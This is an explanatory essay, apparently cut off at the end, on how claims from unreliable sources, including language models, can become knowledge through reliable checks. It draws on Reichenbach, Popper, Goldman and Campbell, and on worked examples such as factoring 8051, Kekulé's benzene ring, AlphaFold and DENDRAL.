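# Knowledge from unreliable generators and reliable checks

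## Finding a claim and justifying it

A source that is usually wrong can still give people knowledge if a reliable check separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Scientists and mathematicians have long worked partly in this way, checking hunches with experiments or proofs. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have given this method new importance because they can propose many proofs, computer programs and hypotheses, some of which are wrong.

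For example, someone who is usually wrong about numbers says that 8051 is 83 times 97. The listener has no reason to trust this, so he checks it by subtracting 83 times 3 (249) from 83 times 100 (8300), which leaves 8051. The guess was unreliable because the speaker might have said 87 times 93 with the same confidence. The multiplication was reliable because it would have exposed that mistake, giving 8091, as readily as it confirmed the correct answer. The listener now knows two factors of 8051, despite the speaker's poor record, because his reason for believing in them is a calculation that anyone can repeat.

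The number 8051 comes from a school mathematics contest. Carl Pomerance, who went on to develop methods for factoring large numbers, recalled in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996) that he had five minutes to factor it. In the passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Clever Way* (2020), he says that he spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, started trying divisors one by one too late, and missed the problem. The trick was to see that 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. A contestant who instead tries the primes in order goes through twenty-two that fail before reaching 83. Whether a contestant sees the trick, tries the primes or guesses, the answer can be checked with the same multiplication.

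### Generators, checkers and specifications

A *generator* is anything that proposes candidate answers, such as a person, a random process or a language model. A *checker* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate by testing it against a *specification*, a precise statement of what a correct answer must satisfy. For the contest problem, the specification might be "two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8051". Without "both greater than 1", the pair 1 and 8051 would be a correct answer, and a checker that multiplies the two numbers would accept it.

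Checkers make two kinds of mistakes. A false acceptance occurs when the checker accepts a wrong answer. For example, a hurried listener checking proposed factors of 8051 might compare only the last digits and accept 87 and 93, because their product also ends in 1. A false rejection occurs when the checker rejects a right answer. A listener who multiplies 83 by 97 on paper has to add 581 and 7470, and if they forget to carry a one, they get 7951 and reject the correct factors.

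A false acceptance leaves the listener believing something false and thinking it verified, which is arguably worse than having no answer. A false rejection wastes a good proposal, though the generator may well produce it again. Judging a checker requires considering both kinds of mistake, since a checker that rejects everything is useless even though it never accepts a falsehood.

### Discovery and justification

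Philosophers have long distinguished how a claim is found from how it is justified. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach observed that people's actual thinking is vague and skips steps that a complete argument would need. He thought no theory of knowledge could be both logically complete and faithful to actual thinking, so he left the study of actual thinking to psychology. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, would instead study a substitute for it, an orderly chain of steps that can each be justified. He called this substitute a "rational reconstruction", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

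Reichenbach gave the example of a mathematician, who finds a theorem in one way and presents it to the public in another. He called the first the *context of discovery*. The published presentation comes close to what he called the *context of justification*, but scientific writing contains too many abbreviations and too much tolerated imprecision to fully satisfy a logician. He held that epistemology is concerned only with justification.

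Nineteenth-century writers already distinguished generating new knowledge from validating it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*. *Freedom in a Scientific Society* (2006) credits Reichenbach's 1938 book with a prominent role in making the distinction standard. Philosophers still disagree about what exactly the distinction separates.

Late in the book, Reichenbach used the distinction to answer an objection. He held that induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, is the only means of extending knowledge. An imagined opponent protests that induction is too ordinary to describe what Newton and Einstein did. On this view, a genius guesses a law, and the success of its predictions later justifies the guess. Reichenbach answered that his claim concerned the relation between Einstein's theory of gravitation and the known facts, not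 how Einstein arrived at the theory. That relation holds regardless of who found the theory or how.

He then gave the example of constructing a triangle from three given quantities, which closely resembles the factoring problem. The given quantities determine the solution, or the class of solutions, and anyone given a candidate can decide by deduction alone whether it is correct. But finding a solution may depend on a feeling for geometrical harmony. Reichenbach remarked that great mathematicians report being guided by a sense of beauty, yet nobody concludes that beauty determines the answer.

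Karl Popper had put the point more bluntly four years earlier, in the 1934 German edition of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He thought there was no logical method of having new ideas, and the act of inventing a theory seemed to him "neither to call for logical analysis nor to be susceptible of it". How a new idea occurs to someone, whether a musical theme or a scientific theory, may interest a psychologist. The logic of knowledge deals with whether a statement can be justified, whether it is testable and whether it contradicts other statements, so it can begin only once somebody has put the statement forward.

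He did describe a method for testing. The scientist deduces consequences from the new theory, looks for contradictions among them, compares the theory with its rivals, and finally checks its predictions against the results of experiments and practical applications. A false prediction refutes the theory, which otherwise stands for the time being.

Reichenbach and Popper agreed that the origin of an idea has no bearing on whether it is justified, but they disagreed about what a successful test shows. Reichenbach held that it makes a theory more probable than the previously known facts had already made it. Popper denied that tests make a theory true or even probable. He argued that any principle for inferring future successes from past ones would itself need support from experience, which would require another such principle, and so on without end. The disagreement matters for claims about the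 physical world, which can pass one test and fail a later one, but not for the case of 8051, where the multiplication settles the question for good.

### Kekulé's snake

The standard example of the distinction comes from chemistry. A benzene molecule has six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, but nobody knew how they fitted together when the German chemist August Kekulé proposed in 1865 that the carbon atoms form a closed ring. At a celebration of the proposal in Berlin twenty-five years later, he said the idea had come to him while he was dozing by the fire, after making little progress on the textbook he was writing. He saw atoms moving in long rows that twisted like snakes, and then one of the snakes seized its own tail. He woke and spent the rest of the night working out the consequences.

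A dream is a very unreliable way to generate a claim, but chemists of the time didn't have to trust Kekulé's, because his 1865 paper on benzene left it out and argued from laboratory evidence. The historian Alan Rocke explains this evidence in *It Began with a Daydream* (2015). The known rules of chemical bonding allow more than 200 arrangements of benzene's atoms, so justifying one structure was much harder than thinking of one.

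Kekulé defended the ring structure by counting isomers, which are compounds made of the same atoms in different arrangements. By 1864 it appeared that replacing one hydrogen atom in benzene always gives a single compound, and that replacing two generally gives three. A symmetrical ring would give these numbers. Its six positions are all alike, so it makes no difference where one replacement goes, while two replacements can be next to each other, separated by one position, or directly opposite. In an open chain of the sort the chemist Archibald Couper had suggested in 1858, a replacement at the end should give a different compound from one in the middle.

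If Kekulé remembered correctly, he had his dream in about 1862. Chemists then believed that they could distinguish two isomers of benzene itself, and that a related compound with only five carbon atoms existed. Rocke judges that the ring hypothesis could not have survived alongside these beliefs. Research in 1863 and 1864 showed that both were wrong. If Kekulé had submitted his ring to his colleagues the morning after the dream, they would probably have wrongly rejected it, even using the best check available.

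The version that passed in 1865 was not entirely right either. Kekulé had placed alternating single and double bonds around the ring, so two neighbouring replacements should behave slightly differently depending on whether a double or a single bond lay between them. But the chemistry seemed to require complete symmetry. In 1872 he kept the ring but amended the theory, suggesting that the bonds rapidly change places.

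It is uncertain whether Kekulé had the dream. Mike Sutton reports in *Chemistry World* that some historians find his account unconvincing, while the Linda Hall Library's *August Kekulé* reports that most accept it. Doubters note that Kekulé told the story only decades later and knew of earlier drawings that might have suggested a ring to him. One scholar has called him a fraud. Rocke is inclined to believe him because by 1890 nobody was contesting his priority, so he had little motive to invent anything, and he spoke solemnly to an audience that took him seriously. Rocke concedes that nobody can document a private mental event, and that an honest old man may misremember one. The case for benzene's structure doesn't depend on the dream, because the isomer counts would be the same even if Kekulé had made up the snake.

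### Language models as generators

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes how a language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The model answers a question by producing one likely token after another. Its training makes its output more like the text people write, and a false sentence can be as typical of that text as a true one. When the training text contains no pattern that singles out the right answer, the model can still produce an answer of the right form.

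In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each wrong date looked just as the right one would have, so a reader couldn't tell from the wording that it was wrong. The three answers together were more informative, because at most one of them could be correct.

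The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect such errors. Take a collection of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors, and use the language model to sort them: a statement counts as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate of the model's own statements ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ,

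where δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and is small after ordinary training. For birthdays the middle term is tiny too, because every person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore state false ones if it goes on naming dates. The authors derive a rule of thumb from this: if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

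Later stages of training could teach the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that common practice discourages this because most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so guessing can only help. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists further causes, including human raters' preference for answers that agree with them. But it also reports evidence that larger models are reasonably good at estimating whether their own answers to multiple-choice questions are right. Such estimates are useful, but they come from the same model as the answer. For a birthday, the reliable check is a public register, which does not depend on the model's training.

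Much then depends on the check, both for a language model's proposal and for the guess about 8051. There are three questions to ask about the check.

Checking an answer by careful multiplication is about as reliable as a check can be. A common substitute is to have a second language model grade the first one's answers, but according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), such graders favour long answers and often pass fluent falsehoods as correct.

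A check can be carried out correctly but on the wrong thing. Someone who misreads 8501 as 8051, for example, can multiply perfectly and still end up with the wrong factors.

Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8051, but it does not show that either number is prime.

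## How a check can justify a claim from an unreliable source

The listener can learn the factors of 8051 from a speaker who is usually wrong. One way to explain this is to treat the guess and the multiplication as parts of a single process, in which the speaker proposes factors and the listener multiplies them and believes the answer only if the product is 8051. The resulting beliefs can be true nearly every time even if most of the proposals are false, because the listener doesn't believe the false ones.

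### Reliable processes

Goldman's theory of justification, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), supports this explanation. He observed that wishful thinking, hasty generalisation and guesswork, which people regard as bad grounds for belief, often produce errors, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs. He proposed that a belief is justified when the process that caused it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Philosophers call this view reliabilism. Goldman did not require perfect reliability, and he thought the ordinary idea of justification was too vague to set an exact minimum.

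Goldman counts guesswork as an unreliable process, so even a checked guess might seem unjustified, because he held that a belief's whole history matters. He denied that reasoning well is enough for knowledge when some of the beliefs someone reasons from are unjustified. For example, a listener might hear a guess that 8051 is 83 times 97, believe it without checking it, and infer that 8051 is not prime. The inference is valid, but his conclusion is no better supported than the guess.

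The listener who multiplies never uses the guess as a premise. Goldman noted that reasoning can start from beliefs or from "entertained hypotheses", which a person merely considers. He also recognised that good reasoning produces falsehoods when it starts from false beliefs, so he required only that it be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that enough of the resulting beliefs are true when the starting beliefs are true. The starting beliefs must also be justified. In the multiplication, they include the beliefs that 3 times 7 is 21 and that the number in question is 8051, but not the guess. The speaker chose which numbers to multiply but had no influence on their product.

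The belief must also depend on the check. If a listener gets a different product and believes the speaker anyway, the belief still relies on guesswork. A listener who believes the speaker immediately and multiplies afterwards is better justified, because Goldman allowed a belief to have several causes at once and required only one of them to have a reliable history throughout.

Goldman pointed out that how reliable a process is depends on how broadly it is described. "Listening to this speaker" is unreliable, but "listening to this speaker and then checking by multiplication" is very reliable. He admitted that he had no precise rule for choosing the description, which philosophers call the generality problem. For a checked guess, it makes sense to include the check in the description, because the check determines what the listener believes. But one still has to decide which kinds of problems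 and proposals to count when working out how often the check fails.

Goldman also limited belief-forming processes, with some hesitation, to events inside the believer's nervous system. This includes mental arithmetic but not a computer program that checks a language model's proofs. The program's user could instead infer that a proof is correct from the beliefs that the program accepted it and that the program rarely accepts bad proofs, but both beliefs would need justification. There is a separate reason to require that justification. *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz, 2006) discusses the objection that a clairvoyant's beliefs can seem unjustified even if clairvoyance is reliable. Someone who trusts a box that lights up for true claims, with no reason to think that the box works, seems to be in the same position.

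### Calculating the reliability of the whole process

The reliability of the process depends on three numbers. The *base rate*, p, is the share of all the generator's candidates that are correct. The *true acceptance rate*, s, is the probability that the checker accepts a correct candidate, and the *false acceptance rate*, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one.

Correct candidates that pass make up a share ps of everything proposed. Wrong candidates make up a share 1 − p, and a fraction f of them pass, which adds (1 − p)f. The *precision* of the process, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, is therefore

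precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose that a generator is right 1% of the time, and that the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are right, and 95 of those pass. The other 9,900 are wrong, and 99 of those pass. Only 95 of the 194 accepted candidates are right, so the precision is about 49%. Most of the answers a checker accepts can therefore be wrong, even if it rarely misjudges either right or wrong answers.

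Either a better generator or a stricter checker raises the precision. If the generator is right half the time, 4,750 right answers and 50 wrong ones pass, and precision rises to about 99%. If the generator stays bad but the checker accepts only one wrong answer in a million, precision rises to about 99.99%. The table gives the precision for several combinations, all with s = 0.95.

| Base rate p | f = 0.01 | f = 0.000001 |
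|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 49% | 99.99% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 49% |

The bottom row shows that even the excellent checker fails if the generator is bad enough. The generator's quality stops affecting the reliability of accepted answers only as f approaches zero. At f = 0, every answer that passes is correct, and a bad generator only lengthens the wait, to about 105 candidates per accepted answer when p is 0.01.

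False rejections lower precision much less than false acceptances do. If the excellent checker rejected half of all right answers, precision at a base rate of 1% would still be about 99.98%.

The false acceptance rate also depends on the generator, because some wrong answers are easier to catch than others. The hurried listener, for example, compares only last digits. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, four give a product ending in 1: 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, and 9 and 9. He therefore accepts about 4% of wrong pairs chosen at random. But if the speaker knows enough arithmetic to propose only pairs with the right last digits, he accepts every wrong pair. The same check can therefore accept a larger share of wrong answers when the generator gets better at producing plausible ones.

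### Adding a second check

One can lower the false acceptance rate by requiring a candidate to pass two checks. If their errors are independent, a wrong candidate that has passed one check is no more likely than any other to pass the other. The acceptance rates then multiply:

precision = ps₁s₂ / (ps₁s₂ + (1 − p)f₁f₂).

Suppose the base rate is 1% and two checks each have s = 0.95 and f = 0.01. Requiring a claim to pass both checks instead of one lowers the false acceptance rate to one in ten thousand and raises precision from 49% to about 99%.

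If the errors are not independent, f₂ must instead be the probability that the second check accepts a wrong candidate *given that the first has accepted it*. If this probability is one half, precision is only about 65%. If the second check accepts every wrong answer that the first accepted, precision is about 48%, slightly lower than with the first check alone, because the second check still rejects some right answers.

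The factors of 8051 illustrate each case. A listener who has compared last digits learns nothing by then checking that the product is odd, because every number ending in 1 is odd. He learns much more by casting out nines, which means adding up a number's digits repeatedly until a single digit remains. This reduces 87 to 6 and 93 to 3. The product of 6 and 3 is 18, which reduces to 9, but 8051 reduces to 5, so 87 and 93 cannot be the factors, although they pass the last-digit check. Of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, 324 (4%) pass the last-digit check and 600 pass casting out nines. Exactly 24 pass both, which is 4% of 600, as expected if the checks are independent. Only two of the 24 are correct, 83 × 97 and 97 × 83, because the base rate of correct random guesses is so low.

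Checks that work in different ways are more likely to have independent errors. Two language models that both favour long answers, for instance, could pass many of the same falsehoods.

### Whether the origin of a claim matters

Reichenbach and Popper held that a claim's origin is irrelevant to its justification. The formula supports this view only when f is practically zero. Suppose two claims have passed the same check, with s = 0.95 and f = 0.01. A reader should be about 99% confident in a claim from a source that is right half the time, but only about 49% confident in one from a source that is right once in a hundred times. A source's track record is therefore still evidence about its claims after they pass an imperfect check.

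In early modern science, a claim's origin mattered much more to its justification. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discovery, logic of* (1998), Bacon, Descartes and Newton claimed to have step-by-step methods for generating new truths, and the main way to justify a claim was to produce it by the correct method. In *Why was the Logic of Discovery Abandoned?* (1980), Laudan argued that this project lost its philosophical purpose in the nineteenth century, when philosophers came to judge theories by testing their consequences. But origin still matters when tests are fallible, because a method that generates better candidates makes the accepted ones more likely to be true.

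Laudan complained that philosophers of discovery were badly confused. Reichenbach insisted that discovery had no philosophical significance, but he also championed the "straight rule" of induction, which Laudan called a technique for discovering regularities. By this rule, someone who finds that 80 out of 100 sampled apples are ripe infers that about 80% of the whole crop is ripe. Here, explaining where the 80% figure came from also gives the reason to believe it.

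Some of the confusion arises because "discovery" and "justification" can mark several contrasts, which Paul Hoyningen-Huene distinguished in a 1987 paper. They may refer to two periods, with thinking first and testing later. They may contrast the process of having an idea with the methods for supporting it. Or they may refer to two questions about the same belief, how people came to hold it and whether they had good reason to. The periods often overlap, since a failed test can suggest the next idea. The two questions remain distinct, although the same fact can help to answer both.

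Laudan later read Reichenbach as saying that a rational reconstruction keeps every feature of an episode that bears on whether the hypothesis is true, and leaves out the rest. On this reading, a generator's track record would belong to justification, even though it is a fact about the claim's origin.

The claim that origin is irrelevant is still useful as a warning against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating an idea's origin as if it settled whether the idea is true. Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, repeats the logician Wesley Salmon's example of dismissing relativity because Einstein was Jewish. He also cites Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach drew his distinction partly to rule out such dismissals. Unlike Einstein's being Jewish, a generator's measured error rate is relevant to whether its answers are true. Mizrahi accepts that when an idea's origin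 is relevant to its truth, the origin should count as part of the idea's justification.

### Opaque networks in science

Philosophers now use the distinction to argue about neural networks, the kind of learned system behind language models and many scientific tools. They call such systems opaque because researchers can read every number inside a network but usually can't tell what rule the numbers implement.

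Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argued that opacity does no harm when a network only suggests where to look. In one of his examples, mathematicians suspected that the geometric properties of knots were connected with their algebraic ones. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property called the signature, σ, from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. The mathematicians worked out which three measurements mattered most to the predictions and used them to form a conjecture. After finding counterexamples, they amended it and proved that there is a constant c such that, for every knot K in a large class called hyperbolic knots,

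|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³,

where slope, vol and inj are geometric quantities. Duede's argument fully succeeds here, because a mathematician can check the proof without knowing that the network existed.

It is slightly weaker for his other example, which concerns where aftershocks follow an earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and a network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities relevant. Duede says the improved theory stands on its own merits, because it fits basic physics and predicts aftershocks better than its predecessor. But a false theory can pass tests like these, so it also matters that the three quantities came from studying a network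 that forecast well.

Duede concedes that opacity is a problem when scientists treat a network's outputs as findings in their own right. To prevent this, Mizrahi proposes that until networks become explainable, scientists should use opaque ones to generate ideas but not to test or justify them. He argues that nobody can say how such a system reached its answer, and that "the computer said so" is not a scientific justification.

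This is a good reason not to believe an unchecked answer from a system with no known record, but it doesn't rule out using an opaque system as a checker. People can estimate a checker's acceptance rates by trying it on cases with known answers, even if they don't understand how it works. But relying on trials alone limits what they can establish. If a checker rejects all 300 wrong candidates in a test, they can be about 95% confident that its false acceptance rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need to see it reject about three million wrong candidates without a mistake, and those candidates would have to resemble the ones it will face later. Nobody needs three million trials of multiplication, because people understand why it works.

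AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a difficult case for both Duede and Mizrahi. According to the Nobel Prize announcement, which Mizrahi quotes, scientists have used AlphaFold 2 to predict the structures of virtually all 200 million known proteins. A biologist who relies on one of these predictions without determining the structure in a laboratory is treating the prediction as a finding.

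In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2026) argues that this can be legitimate because scientists draw their conclusions from a whole workflow, which can be reliable even if the network inside it is not. For example, AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. Its developers made this error less common by also training it on another model's predictions, which show such stretches as loose loops. This extra training raises the base rate in the formula.

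The developers also lowered the false acceptance rate by adding ways to catch the remaining errors. AlphaFold 3 generates many candidate structures and ranks them using a component trained to predict errors. The ranking also penalises overlapping atoms and favours structures with more exposed surface, since stretches without a fixed shape tend to be exposed. The chosen structure comes with confidence scores for its parts, so biologists can be cautious about the doubtful ones.

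The component that predicts errors is part of the same network as the generator, so it could miss the generator's errors. Rathkopf answers that this component learned a different task, which makes it sensitive to errors that the generator keeps making. The developers tested the ranking on data it was not trained on and found that it picked more accurate structures as the number of candidates grew. This is good evidence that the screening works, at least for molecules similar to the ones they tested.

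Rathkopf also describes SEEDS, a weather-forecasting system that generates many possible weather maps for a future date, typically 512, without screening out suspect ones. Some maps may be physically impossible, perhaps because they combine temperatures and pressures that cannot occur together. Each map contributes little to the overall forecast, so the impossible ones do little harm unless they are too common or too correlated. The developers tested the probabilities derived from the whole set against past weather.

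Rathkopf rejects the view that AI only supplies hypotheses for later testing. His argument works where scientists already know enough to recognise likely errors, as they do with proteins and weather. He accepts that it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow where they lack this knowledge.

### Whether generated output can be evidence

Archaeologists often cannot check a reconstruction against the original because the missing pieces no longer exist. In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn discuss IberianVoxel, a system that completes broken Iberian pots as three-dimensional models. They imagine a more advanced successor, AlphaPot, which has accurately restored broken pots whose original shapes were known and now reconstructs one whose original shape nobody knows. The reconstruction could be only a hypothesis, or it could be evidence about where the pot came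 from and who traded it.

Khosrowi and Finn argue that a model's reconstruction of a broken pot is at least what the philosopher Wendy Parker calls higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. The pots in the training data are evidence of what the broken one looked like, and an archaeologist who has never seen them can learn from the reconstruction what they suggest.

Khosrowi and Finn also suggest, more tentatively, that the system's output could be new evidence. On one philosophical view, a pattern comes into existence only when someone or something picks it out. If so, a system that picks out patterns experts can't find would add something new. This is their reply to the objection that any pattern the system uses was already in the training data. They limit the argument to the historical sciences.

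Even if Khosrowi and Finn are right about patterns, the reconstruction is only as credible as the system's track record. They partly acknowledge this when they distinguish a mere hypothesis, whose initial probability is low or uninformative, from one that is highly probable from the start. AlphaPot's success with known pots would justify a high initial probability. The evidence for IberianVoxel is weaker. During its training, a second network checked whether its pots looked real, and archaeologists later judged that their style was correctly Iberian. A reconstruction can pass both checks without resembling the original pot.

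## Knowledge growth by trial and selection, from Popper and Campbell onward

Karl Popper thought any scientific theory may fail its next test, however many it has passed. He held that science makes progress anyway, because people keep proposing new theories and discarding the ones that fail. The psychologist Donald Campbell compared this process to natural selection, and computer scientists wrote programs that search for answers in much the same way.

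### Popper's four steps

Popper, in *Objective Knowledge* (1972), summarised the growth of theories as

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂.

Someone starts with a problem (P₁), proposes a tentative theory (TT), and tries to eliminate its errors (EE) by criticising and testing it. This usually turns up a new problem (P₂). Popper advised proposing several theories for the same problem where possible. He judged progress by how much deeper and less expected the new problem is than the old one. If the new problem is only the old one in disguise, the theory has shifted the difficulty, which he thought could be a decisive objection to it.

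Mercury's orbit illustrates the scheme. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun slowly moves round the Sun. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that it moves about 43 arcseconds per century further than Newton's theory of gravity predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and this discrepancy was the initial problem, P₁.

Urbain Le Verrier, who had correctly predicted Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, suggested in 1859 that unseen matter near the Sun was pulling on Mercury. Astronomers looked for a planet there for decades and never found one. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016, instead of Newton's 2. This gives the right orbit for Mercury but leaves that exponent unexplained. Later calculations of the Moon's motion ruled it out.

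Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, gave the 43 arcseconds without any number chosen to fit them. It also predicted that starlight grazing the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice what a calculation from Newton's theory gives. British astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919 and judged that their results favoured Einstein. The theory then raised a much deeper problem (P₂), which nobody studying Mercury would have expected. The theory's original equations did not allow a universe full of matter to stay the same size, so physicists had to ask whether the universe was expanding.

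Popper recalled in *Science as Falsification* that relativity was by far the most important of the new theories that interested him when he began working on the philosophy of science.

### What a passed test is worth

Popper denied that the eclipse made Einstein's theory probable. He said that it *corroborated* the theory, meaning that the theory had survived a test it could easily have failed. He proposed a measure of this, which can be written

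C = [P(e given h) − P(e)] / [P(e given h) − P(e and h) + P(e)],

where h is the hypothesis, e is the result of the test, and the probabilities take existing background knowledge for granted. C is −1 if the result contradicts the hypothesis.

On Popper's measure C, a bold prediction that comes true corroborates a theory far more than a safe one does. Suppose a universal law h implies a result e, so that P(e given h) = 1. Popper held that the probability of such a law is zero, because it covers infinitely many cases, so P(e and h) is zero too. C is then (1 − P(e)) / (1 + P(e)). If the result had only a 1% chance on background knowledge alone, C is about 0.98. If it had a 90% chance, C is about 0.05.

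But a C of 0.98 does not make the theory 98% likely to be true. Popper held that its probability was zero before the test and remains zero afterwards. The formula for precision also gives zero when the base rate is zero, for any false acceptance rate above zero.

Popper's account therefore supports rejecting theories that fail, but it doesn't support Goldman's idea that a reliable process can justify believing the ones that pass. Popper could accept this limit because he was not trying to explain justified belief. He used "knowledge" to mean the theories themselves, as found in books and libraries, and called it "knowledge without a knower" (Popper 1968).

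The standard objection is that people have to act on theories. An engineer designing a bridge needs to know how steel will behave next year, but Popper insisted that a theory's corroboration is only a report on its past performance. Taken strictly, corroboration gives no reason to prefer the best-tested theory to an untried rival that agrees with every past result and predicts that the bridge will collapse. Popper answered that no theory is certain to be reliable, but that relying on the best-tested one is the most rational choice. Wesley Salmon replied that if past tests are no evidence about the future, Popper had not explained why that choice is rational. In 1974 Popper conceded that there might be a "whiff" of induction in his belief that science gets closer to the truth.

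Salmon's objection is hard to answer for theories about the physical world. Physicists had no complete list of possible theories of gravity, for example. The objection has less force where people can list all the possible answers, because elimination can then establish one of them. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, gives the example of James Watson, who used models to work out how the four bases of DNA line up inside the double helix. Watson knew that one of four combinations would work, so ruling out three would have been enough.

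### Campbell's blind variation

Popper also applied his scheme to living things. When a species solves the problem of reproducing, parents and offspring may crowd each other out, and the species may solve this new problem by evolving a way to scatter its offspring. Campbell developed the comparison with evolution in two essays, "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes" (1960) and "Evolutionary Epistemology" (1974). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, the 1974 essay introduced the term "evolutionary epistemology". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* separates two projects that now share the name: explaining how brains and senses evolved, and using evolution as a model for how ideas and theories change.

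Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, explain that Campbell began with three cases of one thing fitting another. Organisms fit their environments, visual perceptions fit the objects in view, and scientific theories fit the world. He thought the same process explained all of them, and it had three requirements:

- *Variation*: something must produce new candidates. In biology, mutation does this.
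- *Selection*: something must consistently favour some candidates over others, as the environment does.
- *Retention*: something must preserve the successful candidates, as reproduction does.

Without retention, each success is lost. A listener who finds the factors of 8051 and forgets them has to start again.

Campbell called a process *blind* if it generates candidates without using advance knowledge of which ones will succeed. A blind process need not be random. Someone who factors 8051 by trying the primes in order is working systematically but still blindly, because the order is unrelated to what the factors are. The candidates also need not be equally likely. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, points out that mutations are more frequent in some parts of the genome than in others. Biologists still call mutation undirected, because a mutation's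 usefulness does not make it more likely to occur. She thinks Campbell confused matters in 1960 by writing that correct trials are no more likely than incorrect ones. Campbell later suggested replacing "blind" with "unjustified".

Campbell also denied that a blind trial corrects the one before it. Someone trying to factor 8051 who tries 81 × 97, gets 7857, notices that this is 194 too small and adds 2 to the first number is not searching blindly. Campbell would have said this person is using knowledge gained from earlier trials, in this case knowledge of how multiplication works.

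### Selectors inside the head

Testing every possible action by carrying it out can take a lot of effort or be fatal. A simple organism may find its way by moving until it bumps into something and then changing direction. An animal with eyes can rule out a blocked path without touching the obstacle. Campbell called sight a *vicarious selector* because it stands in for the collision. Memory and thought can also stand in for action, as when someone imagines jumping a stream and decides against it. Campbell held that these inner selectors themselves arose through blind variation and selection. Heylighen (1993) describes how further selectors can develop on top of existing ones, producing several levels of organisation and more intelligent behaviour.

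An inner selector is a checker in this report's sense, and it makes both kinds of mistakes. Sight can substitute for bumping into things because most solid objects block light. Clear glass doesn't, so birds fly into windows, which is a false acceptance. Fog can cause a false rejection because it blocks light but isn't solid.

A fallible selector can still save much work. Suppose a scientist has 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and she decides which ones to test by thinking about them. If she keeps 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones, she is left with 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones. She needs 108 experiments instead of 1,000 and loses one good idea. The experiments will expose the 99 bad ideas she kept, but they can't reveal the good idea she rejected, because she never tests it. Chemists in 1862 could have rejected Kekulé's ring in this way, since it contradicted things they wrongly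 believed about benzene.

### Generate and test

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, studied problem solving as a search a computer could carry out. In the simplest form of search, which they called *generate and test*, one part of a program proposes candidates and another part tests them until one passes. The method needs little knowledge of the problem, but it may take a very long time.

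In a lecture published in 1976, Newell and Simon compared two ways of solving an equation of the form ax + b = cx + d. A program could propose numbers one after another and substitute each for x to test it, or it could use algebra to rearrange the equation. For 5x + 3 = 2x + 24, algebra gives 3x = 21, so the only candidate is 7. The test is the same in both cases, but a generator that uses algebra proposes the right answer immediately.

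Simonton distinguishes weak methods, which cannot guarantee success, from strong methods such as the quadratic formula. Many programs fall between these extremes. They contain enough knowledge to exclude most candidates but not enough to identify the right one.

A famous example is DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and colleagues began at Stanford University in 1965 to work out the structure of organic molecules. Its main evidence came from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into electrically charged fragments and records their masses. Lederberg had devised a procedure for listing every possible arrangement of a given set of atoms without repeats. For larger molecules the list was far too long to test, so the team gave the program chemists' rules for reading the spectrum, which limited the structures it generated. The program then predicted a spectrum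 for each remaining structure and compared it with the real one.

One of its rules was for recognising ketones, molecules in which a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom sits between two other carbon groups. A ketone tends to break on one side or the other of this carbon-oxygen pair, and either way the pair can stay with the fragment that the instrument records. Adding the masses of the two recorded fragments therefore counts the pair twice, and because the pair has a mass of 28, the total is 28 more than the mass of the whole molecule.

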